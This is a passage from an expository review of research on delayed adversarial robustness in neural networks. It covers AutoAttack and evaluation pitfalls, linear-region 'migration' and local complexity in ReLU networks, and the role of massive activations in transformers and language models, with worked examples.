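- **Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio.** This version replaces cross-entropy by a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
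- **FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack.** FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It uses the gradients of the scores themselves, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient doesn't affect it.
- **Square Attack.** This attack makes random changes to the image and keeps those that help. It needs only the network's scores and no gradients.

In the standard version, the gradient-based parts take 100 steps per run and Square Attack queries the network up to 5,000 times per image.

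The difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores) is, in its simplest form,

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Suppose the correct class has a score of 12 and the next two have 4 and 2. The loss is −(12 − 4)/(12 − 2) = −0.8. If training multiplies every score by ten, the loss is −80/100, which is still −0.8, and its gradient with respect to the image doesn't change either. But the gap between the top two scores grows from 8 to 80, which is large enough that the correct-class term in the gradient of a cross-entropy attack rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Dividing by the spread of the scores removes the effect of their scale, and a large gap doesn't make the loss underflow because the formula contains no exponentials.

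The choice of loss can determine whether a defence appears robust. One of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% with the ratio loss. The choice of attack matters too. For another defence, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack cut it to 20.44%. Across 49 networks from published papers, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than originally reported for all but one, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Of AutoAttack's four components, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss was the most reliable, never more than 12 points behind the best, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

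Croce and Hein regard AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist for such tests. Researchers following it should use several different kinds of attack, check that each attack has converged, and adapt attacks to the particular network. AutoAttack largely covers the first two steps, but no fixed set of attacks can be adapted to each network.

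### The two checks with AutoAttack

Humayun and colleagues include one AutoAttack result in an appendix and report that robustness to this stronger attack rises too. The caption omits the network, the radius and the number of steps. They also write that the rise occurs during delayed generalisation. If they mean this literally, test accuracy was rising late in the same run, and that alone would produce some late rise in robust accuracy. The result is evidence against the idea that PGD's failure explains the whole rise, but it doesn't show how much of the robustness on photographs is real.

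The replication by Fahradyan and colleagues is better documented, and they chose AutoAttack to rule out gradient masking. Three of the four attacks in AutoAttack don't depend on the cross-entropy loss, so vanishing gradients of that loss can't explain late rises in robustness that appear under all of them. For the networks and radii in the replication, the late improvement is very probably real.

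They used a smaller version of AutoAttack than the standard one, however:

| Setting | Standard AutoAttack | Fahradyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per run, gradient-based parts | 100 | 10 |
| Runs, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 5 restarts |
| Runs, Auto-PGD with the ratio loss, and FAB | 9 target classes | 5 restarts |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 2,000 queries, images only |

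Extra restarts make up for some of the missing steps, but Auto-PGD needs time to adjust its step size. It first considers reducing the step size after 22 steps in a 100-step run and after three in a ten-step run. Fahradyan and colleagues also don't mention target classes. If they used the untargeted versions, their estimates of robust accuracy may be too high. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeting particular classes lowered one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the shorter Square Attack may matter more, because it was usually the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks.

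These shortcuts matter less for photographs because the radii are so small. A network's output changes little over a distance of 0.0025, so a few attack steps should come close to the worst perturbation. But the small radii also limit what the replication can confirm, since an image may withstand every perturbation of 0.0025 and still have an adversarial example at 0.01. The evidence for the late rises that Humayun and colleagues report on photographs, at radii from 0.03 to 0.20, therefore still comes mainly from PGD. The replication is better able to confirm their results on MNIST, because both groups tested fully connected networks at 0.03.

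Walker and colleagues also saw robustness decline in a CIFAR-10 run. They trained with the squared error and attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255, a combination that makes masking unlikely. Their training set was small, so the comparison with the original runs is not exact, but the decline is what one would expect if some of the robustness that PGD measured on CIFAR-10 was not real.

### Steps, radii and pixel scales

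Another weakness of the PGD attack on photographs is that its ten steps could move a pixel by only 0.156 in total, too little for the two largest radii. If the attack starts from a random point, as PGD usually does, the problem begins at smaller radii, because a pixel may start at one limit and need to reach the other, a distance of 2ε. Ten steps are sure to cover that distance only for radii up to 0.078, and four of the six radii are larger. At a radius of 0.20, a pixel with a consistent gradient would end up on average only about 0.13 from its original value in the intended direction. The curves at large radii on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette are therefore probably too high. The MNIST attack took 100 steps, enough to cross any of these distances several times.

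This weakness stays the same throughout training, so it affects the height of the curves more than the timing of their rise. Step size also seems to matter less than the loss. In Croce and Hein's comparison of attacks on 43 adversarially robust networks, average robust accuracy with cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%.

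On MNIST, all the radii in both studies are below the usual benchmark of 0.3, and the 0.03 in the replication is a tenth of it.

Any comparison with a benchmark radius assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Neither group states the scale of its inputs. Many training programs standardise images by subtracting the average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation, which for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of the full brightness range. A radius applied after standardisation corresponds to a much smaller change in the image:

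| Stated radius | Grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1 | Grey levels if standardised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 51 | 13 |

Humayun and colleagues' step size is almost exactly 4/255, which suggests but doesn't prove that they scaled pixel values from 0 to 1. If they standardised their images instead, their smallest CIFAR-10 attack radius would be only a quarter of the benchmark radius, and near-equal clean and robust accuracy would be less surprising.

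### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

Researchers compare robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It lists each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). In 2020, the best of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. Adversarial training has improved since then, and Bunzel reports 75.28% for a network with 93.6% clean accuracy.

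Fahradyan and colleagues provide a rough comparison for ordinary training. In an experiment on large activations, they measured how many of a small vision transformer's CIFAR-10 predictions stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were correct. The unmodified network had 71.88% clean accuracy, and 39.84% of its predictions stayed the same, apparently at the radius of 0.0025 that they used for this network elsewhere. Its robust accuracy was therefore at most 39.84%, since robust accuracy counts only the correct predictions that stay the same. Ordinary training thus preserved at most 55% of this network's clean accuracy, while Bunzel's best network preserved 80% against perturbations more than twelve times as large.

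The small GPT did better in its own test. It predicted 63.48% of characters correctly, and 59.38% of its predictions survived the attack on its embeddings. However, the test did not include Square Attack, and its radius of 0.01 has no equivalent in pixels.

The transformer result may not carry over to a ResNet18, and a longer run might have given a higher figure. A direct comparison would require running the standard AutoAttack at 8/255, with a stated pixel scale, on the long-trained CIFAR-10 ResNet18 whose PGD accuracy almost reached its test accuracy.

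## Linear regions and their movement away from the data

The AutoAttack results suggest that at least some of the late robustness is real, so the network must still be changing long after it has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues explain this change geometrically. A network with ReLU activations divides its input space into regions and computes an affine function on each. They found that the boundaries between regions first crowd around the data and later move away, towards the decision boundary. They call this movement region migration and argue that it causes both delayed generalisation and delayed robustness.

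### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, called its pre-activation. A ReLU neuron is on if its pre-activation is positive. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds fixed numbers, so its output is an affine function of its input.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the output

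f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

Below x = 0, both neurons are off and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on, and f(x) = 2x. Above 1, both are on, and f(x) = 2x − 3(x − 1) = 3 − x. This network has three linear regions, with slopes 0, 2 and −1, and its graph bends only where a neuron switches on or off.

The same holds for any number of inputs. With one hidden layer, the network computes W₂ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the layers' weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ their biases. Within a region the ReLU has the same effect as a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Therefore

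f(x) = Ax + b, with A = W₂DW₁ and b = W₂Db₁ + b₂

A deeper network has one such matrix D for each hidden layer. The matrix A is the network's Jacobian in that region. For two classes, the gradient in the flip-distance formula is the difference between their rows of A.

A neuron's boundary is the set of inputs at which its pre-activation is zero. A first-layer neuron's boundary is a straight line if the input has two coordinates, and a flat hyperplane if it has more. Boundaries of deeper neurons bend where they cross those of earlier ones. Patel and Montúfar summarise earlier results in which the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers and input coordinates, though networks with random weights typically have far fewer. Humayun and colleagues consider an exact count intractable even in a small neighbourhood of an image, because the neighbourhood has as many dimensions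 as the image has pixel values.

### Counting boundaries near an input

They approximate the count with a measure that they call local complexity. For an input x, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose P random directions v₁ to v_P, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another.
2. Place two points along each direction, x + r·v and x − r·v, where r is a small radius.
3. Compute every first-layer neuron's pre-activation at all 2P points.
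4. Count each neuron whose pre-activation is positive at some points and negative at others, since its boundary must pass between them.
5. Apply the activation function, feed the resulting points into the next layer, and count again in the same way.
6. Add up the counts from all the layers.

In most of the experiments P is 25 and r is 0.005, so 50 points surround each image. Humayun and colleagues average the result over about 1,000 training images, and do the same for test images and random points in the range of the data. The measure doesn't depend on labels or the loss.

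For example, suppose a single layer has one neuron with weights (1, −1) and bias 0.05, and another with weights (1, 1) and bias −1.5. Let x = (1, 1) and r = 0.1, and let the two directions run along the axes.

| Point | Pre-activation, weights (1, −1) | Pre-activation, weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 1) | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| (0.9, 1) | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1.1) | −0.05 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.15 | 0.4 |

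The neuron with weights (1, −1) changes sign, so its boundary cuts the neighbourhood. The other neuron stays positive at all four points. This layer's local complexity at x is therefore 1.

In a single layer, a neuron with weights w and bias b adds to the count exactly when |w · x + b| is smaller than r times the largest |w · v|. Here the left side is 0.05 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, and the right side is 0.1 for both, so only the first adds to the count. Multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by ten multiplies both sides by ten, so the count stays the same even though the neuron's output becomes ten times steeper. Local complexity therefore measures where the boundaries are but not how steep the function is between them.

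It is also a count of boundaries, and the number of regions can be much larger. Ten straight lines can divide a plane into as many as 56 regions.

### How good the approximation is

Humayun and colleagues first tested the method on a 50-layer linear network with random weights and no biases, in which every neuron's boundary passes through the origin. The method found all the boundaries with radii from 0.0001 to 10 and as few as two directions. This was an easy test, because in such a network the pre-activations at r·v and −r·v are exact opposites, so the sign has to change.

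A more informative test compared local complexity with exact counts of the linear regions. It used 500 training images, a radius of 0.001 and 20 copies of a three-layer network saved during 100,000 steps of training on MNIST. The exact counts came from SplineCam, a program that computes the regions from the network's weights. Both curves fell, rose and fell again. They could agree only in shape, because SplineCam counts regions and local complexity counts boundaries. The network was also shallow and the radius tiny, conditions in which the approximation should work best.

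The method can miss boundaries at larger radii because it follows only the corners of the neighbourhood, and an earlier layer may have folded the space between them. Suppose the input is a single number x and the first layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). A second-layer neuron adds these together and subtracts 0.5, so its pre-activation is |x| − 0.5 and it has boundaries at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. With r = 1 around x = 0, the method tests x = −1 and x = 1. The pre-activation is 0.5 at both points, so the method misses both boundaries, although the pre-activation at x = 0 is −0.5. With r = 0.2, it correctly finds no second-layer boundary within the radius.

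Humayun and colleagues tested when this distortion becomes serious by measuring how much the layers of a CIFAR-10 convolutional network stretched the neighbourhoods of 1,000 training images. The distortion stayed low at radii up to 0.014, which includes their usual radius of 0.005, and grew almost exponentially with depth at larger radii. They report that local complexity follows a similar course at larger radii, but those measurements are less reliable.

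### Three phases of training

In all their experiments with delayed generalisation or delayed robustness, Humayun and colleagues divide the changes in local complexity during training into three phases, although the first doesn't always occur.

| Phase | Local complexity near the data | Training and test accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First descent | Falls from its initial value | Rise; on MNIST both peak here | Main rise not yet begun |
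| Ascent | Climbs near training and test images | On CIFAR-10 both peak here | Main rise not yet begun |
| Second descent (region migration) | Falls again | Already level, or rising late if generalisation is delayed | Main rise |

In the fully connected MNIST network, the second descent and the rise in robust accuracy both began at about step 10,000. In the ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, migration began after test accuracy had settled. The timing was less clear-cut in the small GPT, where the second descent started before test accuracy peaked and continued while robust accuracy rose.

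The earlier phases vary more, and the first descent is missing from the MNIST runs with initial weights eight times the usual size. Humayun and colleagues write that the ascent generally lasts until the network interpolates its training data, but this is hard to reconcile with the MNIST networks whose training accuracy peaked during the first descent. In their experiments, only the second descent is consistently related to grokking, and it always comes before the late rise in test or robust accuracy.

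Patel and Montúfar found the same late fall in a fully connected network on MNIST, using their own definition of local complexity. Fahradyan and colleagues found it alongside rising robustness in all the architectures they tested. Humayun and colleagues report that it also occurs in networks trained on randomly labelled MNIST images. Those labels follow no pattern, so the networks can't generalise. Region migration is therefore not a sign that a network has discovered the true rule behind its data.

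### Where the boundaries go

In the MNIST experiments, local complexity also fell around the random points during the second descent. Humayun and colleagues found this perplexing, because if the boundaries had simply scattered away from the images, there should have been more of them near random points. They used SplineCam to look for where the boundaries had gone.

*SplineCam* (2023) presents its program as the first provably exact way to compute how a piecewise linear network partitions its input space. The program works on a small part of that space, typically a flat two-dimensional window. For each neuron, it finds the line in the window where the pre-activation is zero, and these lines together outline the regions. Humayun and colleagues chose planes that pass through three training images. In their pictures, the lines are dense around the images before migration and later bunch together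 along the decision boundary.

At step 95,381 of a run with enlarged initial weights, two windows near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 linear regions. Two windows of the same area away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. On average, the density was 3.2 times higher near the boundary.

All four counts come from one step of one run, so they show only that the regions were concentrated at that step. The evidence that the regions had moved there comes from the pictures at different steps. The run used for the counts also showed delayed generalisation, which makes it less typical than the runs with ordinary initial weights. Another limitation is that an adversarial perturbation almost never lies in the plane of three training images. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves extending SplineCam efficiently to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

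Özkan and Hirsch (2026) provide independent evidence in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*. They drew straight lines between pairs of held-out examples in a breast cancer dataset and counted how often neurons switched on or off along each line. For networks with random weights, they derived a formula that accurately predicted the count. After training, the count was lower between examples of the same class and higher between examples of different classes, so the boundaries between linear regions had moved toward where the class changes. But they compared only untrained and trained networks and tested no attacks, so their results don't show whether the boundaries moved late in training or whether the move made the network more robust.

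Migration may be a trend in the average, with individual boundaries still crossing the data from time to time. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) followed small two-layer networks that distinguished two classes of MNIST digits, and found that hidden neurons kept switching on and off for given images even late in training. Each switch means that a boundary has passed across the image. In an animation of one of their own runs, Humayun and colleagues also saw the partition switch periodically from one robust arrangement to another during migration.

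### From larger regions to robustness

The argument that region migration makes a network robust has several steps, some of which Humayun and colleagues leave implicit:

1. Late in training, fewer neuron boundaries pass close to the data.
2. Each image therefore lies in a larger region, on which the network computes a single affine function.
3. A permitted perturbation stays inside that region, or at least meets few boundaries.
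4. Inside the region, the scores change too slowly for the perturbation to close the gap between the correct class and the others.
5. The network's answer therefore stays the same.

The measurements of local complexity support the claim that boundaries leave the immediate surroundings of the data. They are much weaker evidence that a perturbation stays inside one region, because an attack can reach much farther than the measurements do. Each test point lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.005 from the image. An ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 0.03 can change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, which moves the image up to 0.03 × 28 = 0.84, or 168 times as far. An image could therefore have no boundary within 0.005 and still have hundreds within reach of the attack.

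The claim about slope is a separate assumption, and a larger region doesn't guarantee it. An affine classifier has no neuron boundaries, so its local complexity is zero everywhere and the whole input space is one region. The earlier example of such a classifier for MNIST, with a gap of 1 and a gradient of 0.01 per pixel, withstood any perturbation smaller than 0.128. If the gradient is 0.1 per pixel and the gap is still 1, a perturbation of 0.013 is enough to change the answer, even though the region still covers the whole input space. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues gives another example of a linear classifier that is accurate but fragile.

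Robustness improves only if the decision boundary moves further from the data, and a concentration of region boundaries near the decision boundary does not imply that it is far from the data. For example, two training points from different classes might lie at x = 0 and x = 1. In one network, the gap between the class scores is the straight line 2x − 1, which changes sign at 0.5. In a second network, the gap is −1 up to x = 0.45, climbs steeply to 1 at x = 0.55 and stays there. The second network has the geometry that region migration should produce, with flat regions around the data and bends beside the decision boundary. But its gap also changes sign at 0.5, so the two networks are equally robust. If the steep section ran from 0.05 to 0.15 instead, the regions around both points would still be flat, but a change of just over 0.1 would be enough to fool the network at x = 0.

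A network can have many region boundaries near an image without being fragile. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis that found many regions in trained networks were redundant because their affine functions were nearly the same. Crossing a boundary between two such regions hardly changes the scores.

A region that contains every permitted perturbation would guarantee robustness if its slope were also small compared with the gap. Humayun and colleagues have some evidence on the slope. They coloured the regions in their SplineCam pictures by the size of A, and the largest values were near the decision boundary. But the pictures compare different places in one network, so they don't show that the slope near the data fell as robustness rose. Walker and colleagues later focused on the matrix A itself rather than the size of the regions, and argued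 that its rows must align with the input.

### A theory of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar set out to explain the link between regions and robustness mathematically, for ReLU networks with a single output. They define local complexity as the expected density of boundaries around the data when small random noise shifts every neuron's bias. The noise makes the measure less sensitive to the exact position of any one boundary. Their approximate formula is

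local complexity ≈ the sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))

Here zᵢ(x) is neuron i's weighted input before the bias, ∇zᵢ(x) is its gradient with respect to the network's input x, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the noisy bias. The sum includes only neurons that can affect the output at x. A neuron adds most to the sum when its weighted input is near its switching point and responds strongly to changes in x.

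For a network with a single neuron, v · ReLU(wx − β), the density at x is |w|ρ(wx), which doesn't depend on the output weight v. Multiplying v by ten makes the function ten times steeper but doesn't change local complexity, so this measure has the same limitation as the simple count.

Their main result on robustness accounts for such scaling. It states, apart from correction terms that are usually small, that

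average slope ≤ local complexity × C / (L · c)

L is the number of layers and c is a constant that depends on the noise. C is the largest factor by which the layers after any given layer can magnify a change. A fall in local complexity therefore limits the slope only if C doesn't grow too much. If local complexity halves while C triples, the upper limit on the slope rises by 50%.

Patel and Montúfar trained a fully connected network with four layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 MNIST images. With initial weights twice the standard size, local complexity and the average slope at test images both fell late in training, and robust accuracy rose. With standard initial weights, local complexity again fell and robust accuracy rose, but the slope didn't fall, and in one run it spiked. They attribute the steeper slope to a larger C and say that their theory doesn't fully describe the dynamics in such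 cases.

This result counts against the simplest version of the migration argument, that the network becomes robust because it becomes flat around the data. Humayun and colleagues claim that delayed robustness is widespread with standard initial weights. Robustness could still have improved if the gap between the scores grew faster than the slope, since only their ratio matters. Neither local complexity nor the average slope measures that ratio.

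Patel and Montúfar also connect local complexity to the dimension of what the network learns. At a given input, the rank of a layer's Jacobian is the number of independent directions in which a small change to the input alters that layer's output. They proved that networks with low average rank have low local complexity, provided the neurons' gradients stay bounded. In six runs on an artificial problem with 100 inputs, the correlation between local complexity and rank was 0.85 in the second layer and above 0.95 in the third and fourth. If a layer's output doesn't change along some direction, a small perturbation in that direction can't affect the rest of the network. On MNIST, the rank behaved in a more complicated way.

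### Regions as circuits

Researchers who try to explain a network's behaviour from its parts often describe it in terms of circuits, which are loosely subsets of the neurons, and the weights connecting them, that carry out some computation. Humayun and colleagues point out that each linear region has its own circuit, made up of the neurons that are active in that region. Crossing into a neighbouring region adds one neuron to the circuit or removes one from it. On this view, local complexity measures how many different circuits operate near an input, and region migration leaves only a few near the data.

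They found this thinning out most clearly in the deeper layers, where a single circuit could cover a large area around the training images. They compare it to the "cleanup" phase that other researchers described in networks learning modular arithmetic, when the network removes what remains of its memorised answers. In *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) restate the whole explanation in terms of circuits that migrate away from the training samples.

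Most explanations of grokking use the word "circuit" differently. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compares a circuit that memorises the training examples with one that generalises. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but produces larger scores from weights of the same total size, so training eventually favours it. A circuit in this sense is a method of solving the task, and it can serve many inputs. In the geometric sense, each linear region has its own circuit, so two images belong to different circuits if a single unimportant neuron is active for one and inactive for the other, even if the network handles them in the same way. A fall in local complexity near the data is consistent with one method replacing another, but counting regions can't identify either method.

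### Timing, cause and what remains unexplained

Humayun and colleagues call local complexity a progress measure, a term from earlier work for a single number that is causally linked to the state of a network's training. Their experiments give good evidence that local complexity and delayed robustness are linked in time. The second descent preceded the late rise in accuracy, and changes to the training setup often affected both. For example, both came earlier with more MNIST training data, and batch normalisation, which suppresses delayed robustness, also weakened migration.

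Such experiments don't isolate the cause, because a larger dataset or a normalisation layer changes many other things. For instance, score gaps that keep growing after interpolation might move the boundaries and separately make the network more robust. A better test would move the boundaries in a trained network without changing its clean accuracy or score gaps. Fahradyan and colleagues came closer by removing a few very large activations from trained networks. This raised local complexity and made the predictions less stable under attack, but it also lowered clean accuracy.

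A fall in the number of regions can also accompany failure. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* reports that seven of its 30 MNIST runs ended with every hidden neuron off. Such a network gives the same output for all its training images, so small perturbations hardly matter, but it can't tell the digits apart. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a network trained on unlabelled images, caused by removing a component that normally prevents it. After about 150 steps the network had only about 5% of its initial regions, but the variation among its representations of different images didn't start to decline steadily until about step 400. The falling region count was an early sign that this network was losing information, but the count alone doesn't distinguish this kind of simplification from a useful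 one.

Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why local complexity falls, rises and falls again. They also say they don't quite understand why the network first concentrates region boundaries around the training data and then moves them away. They can explain why the region boundaries would end up near the decision boundary. A good classifier gives nearly constant answers within a class and changes quickly between classes, so a piecewise linear function approximates it best with most of its bends near the decision boundary. But this argument applies from the first step of training, and they say it is not clear why the migration occurs so late.

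Patel and Montúfar offer a partial answer, which they call a heuristic. It builds on earlier work that explained delayed generalisation by a transition from nearly linear learning to learning new features. While learning is nearly linear, the weights stay near their initial values, and Patel and Montúfar proved for two-layer networks that local complexity can't change much during this stage. Earlier theory suggests that in the later stage, weight decay pushes the network towards solutions with small weights, which have low local complexity.

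This would explain a long wait followed by a fall, but it fits the experiments only loosely. In most runs, local complexity had already fallen and risen before the second descent instead of staying constant. The theory behind the later stage also assumes smooth networks, which ReLU networks are not, and relies on weight decay, which Humayun and colleagues set to zero in their experiments on photographs. Patel and Montúfar leave a detailed analysis of how local complexity changes during training as an open problem.

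## Very large activations and the same effect in language models

Humayun and colleagues described region migration but had no theory of what causes it. Fahradyan and colleagues propose that it happens because a few of the network's internal values become very large during training and push each input's representation away from the neurons' boundaries. They support this claim with a theorem and with experiments that remove the large values. They also look for the same process in language models with more than a billion weights.

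### What massive activations are

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, most of which are similar in size. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few are thousands of times larger than the rest. They loosely define an activation as massive if its size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, an open language model, the largest was 2,622 and the median 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations in a layer were massive. These massive activations always occupied the same two coordinates, at the first token (a word or piece of a word) and at the first full stop or line break.

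The model depends on these few values. Setting them to zero cut its average accuracy on five standard tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but replacing them with their average over many texts left it at 68.94%. They therefore carry almost no information about the particular text and act like a constant bias.

Fahradyan and colleagues found activations of about 15,000 in a ResNet18, 6,000 in a small GPT and 2,000 in a vision transformer. They say that nobody had found massive activations outside transformers before, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) had already reported a related pattern, outlier features, in non-transformer networks. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is large for most tokens, whereas massive activations in LLaMA2 occur at very few tokens. Every token in Fahradyan and colleagues' GPT has large values, so "outlier feature" may be the better name. *Interpreting CLIP* compared 39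 image models and found outlier features only in those that coped well with natural changes to ImageNet photographs, which is a different property from adversarial robustness.

### How a large coordinate increases the distance to a boundary

Suppose that a representation x reaches a neuron with weights w and bias b. The distance from x to the neuron's boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. For example, let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and b = −0.5. At x = (1, 0.5) the distance is |0.6 + 0.4 − 0.5| = 0.5. If the first coordinate grows to 100, the distance is |60 + 0.4 − 0.5| = 59.9. A neuron with weights (0, 1) ignores the first coordinate, so its distance doesn't change.

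Fahradyan and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 turns this into a guarantee for one layer. It makes two assumptions, with the same number η between 0 and 1 in both:

- One coordinate k dominates the representation, so that the Euclidean length of all the other coordinates together is less than η|xₖ|.
- Every neuron gives coordinate k enough weight, so that |wₖ| is more than η times the length of the neuron's other weights, w₋ₖ.

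The representation is then further than δ from every boundary in the layer if, for every neuron,

|xₖ| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|wₖ| − η‖w₋ₖ‖)

The proof works because the term wₖxₖ is too large for the other terms and the bias to cancel.

Theorem 3.2 extends the result to a whole network of fully connected ReLU layers with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. These connections carry a large positive coordinate forward, and the ReLU outputs can only increase it. A perturbation can also grow, by a factor of up to 1 + α per layer, where α is the most any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector. If both assumptions hold in every layer, and the large coordinate starts high enough to allow for this growth, no perturbation of length δ or less crosses any boundary.

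These assumptions are hard to satisfy. In a layer with 200 coordinates and weights of equal size, the dominant coordinate must be about 200 times as large as a typical one, which is plausible for a massive activation. But if the weights are drawn from a normal distribution, a network with four such layers will probably have at least one neuron that gives the dominant coordinate almost no weight, and the required ratio typically exceeds 100,000. Training may produce more favourable weights, but Fahradyan and colleagues don't report whether their networks satisfy the conditions. The allowance for growth can also be huge. With α = 2, a perturbation may be 3¹¹, or about 177,000, times larger when it reaches the twelfth layer.

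Under these assumptions, when a positive coordinate dominates, each neuron is on if its weight on that coordinate is positive and off if it is negative. Two inputs with the same dominant coordinate therefore activate the same neurons and lie in the same linear region. If one coordinate dominated for all the data, the network would compute a single affine function on all of it and could do no more than a linear classifier. In their MNIST network, Fahradyan and colleagues found large values in different coordinates for different digits, which would allow a separate affine function for each digit. Language models usually have their massive activations in the same coordinates whatever the text, so the theorem can't literally describe them.

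Even where the theorem applies, it covers only the layers from the large activation onward, because pixel values between 0 and 1 are too small. Earlier layers may already have magnified a small change to the image. The theorem also guarantees only that the function is affine near the input, not that its slope is small enough for robustness.

### Normalisation changes the argument

Fahradyan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out attention and normalisation. This is a serious gap for transformers, because each block usually rescales the representation before using it. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied the normalisation common in recent language models, which divides a representation by its length and multiplies it by the square root of its number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, no value can then exceed 64, however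 large it was before.

Normalisation turns the representation (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). If the large value grows to 1,000, the result is about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002). The large coordinate barely changes, so it can't move the representation much further from a boundary. But the other coordinates become ten times smaller, and so does any perturbation of them. Massive activations might therefore make a transformer more stable by suppressing differences between inputs. Local complexity would also fall, because the small neighbourhood used to measure it would shrink.

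*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) explains the large values without mentioning robustness. It argues that they regulate gradients during training, at tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention. Fahradyan and colleagues say it is unclear what makes massive activations emerge, or why networks use a few enormous values instead of many moderately large ones.

Residual connections seem to be necessary for activations to stay large through the network. In an eight-layer MNIST network without them, Fahradyan and colleagues saw large activations appear in the first layer and fade in later ones. But Humayun and colleagues found region migration and late robustness in fully connected and convolutional networks without residual connections. So massive activations that persist through the network may be one cause of migration, but they can't be the only one.

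### Removing the large activations

To test whether massive activations cause region migration, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest ones to zero in trained networks, then did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
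|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT Tiny) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

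Removing the largest activations lowered consistency and raised local complexity in all three networks, while removing random ones changed little. Pictures of a small MNIST network show a similar effect. After the researchers removed the dominant activation, the number of linear regions in a two-dimensional window of the last layer's input space rose from 3,083 to 4,558, and boundaries again crowded around the images. Reducing the activation to 66% and then 33% of its value had smaller effects in the same direction.

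The fall in clean accuracy could also explain this result. GPT's accuracy dropped from 63.48% to 25.98%, so the operation damaged the network badly. A damaged network may score its top answer only slightly above the others, so that a small perturbation can change the prediction. Measuring consistency instead of robust accuracy avoids penalising predictions that were already wrong, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

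The random activations are a weak control because most of them are tiny, so setting them to zero barely disturbs the network. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of losing massive activations from the effect of serious damage in general. A better control would damage the network another way, such as by adding noise to its weights until GPT's accuracy also fell to about 26%, and then measure consistency.

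The vision transformer provides the best evidence against the damage explanation. It lost only about a sixth of its accuracy but almost half its consistency. In GPT, accuracy fell by a factor of 2.4 and consistency by a factor of 30. These differences suggest that the large activations have a particular role in stability, although accuracy and consistency need not fall at the same rate.

That role might have little to do with linear regions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that coordinates with extreme values in the last layer of language models, including Pythia-12B, make the models favour frequent words. A model that often defaults to a frequent word will give the same prediction under many perturbations. If the activations that Fahradyan and colleagues removed have this function, removing them would reduce consistency for that reason alone.

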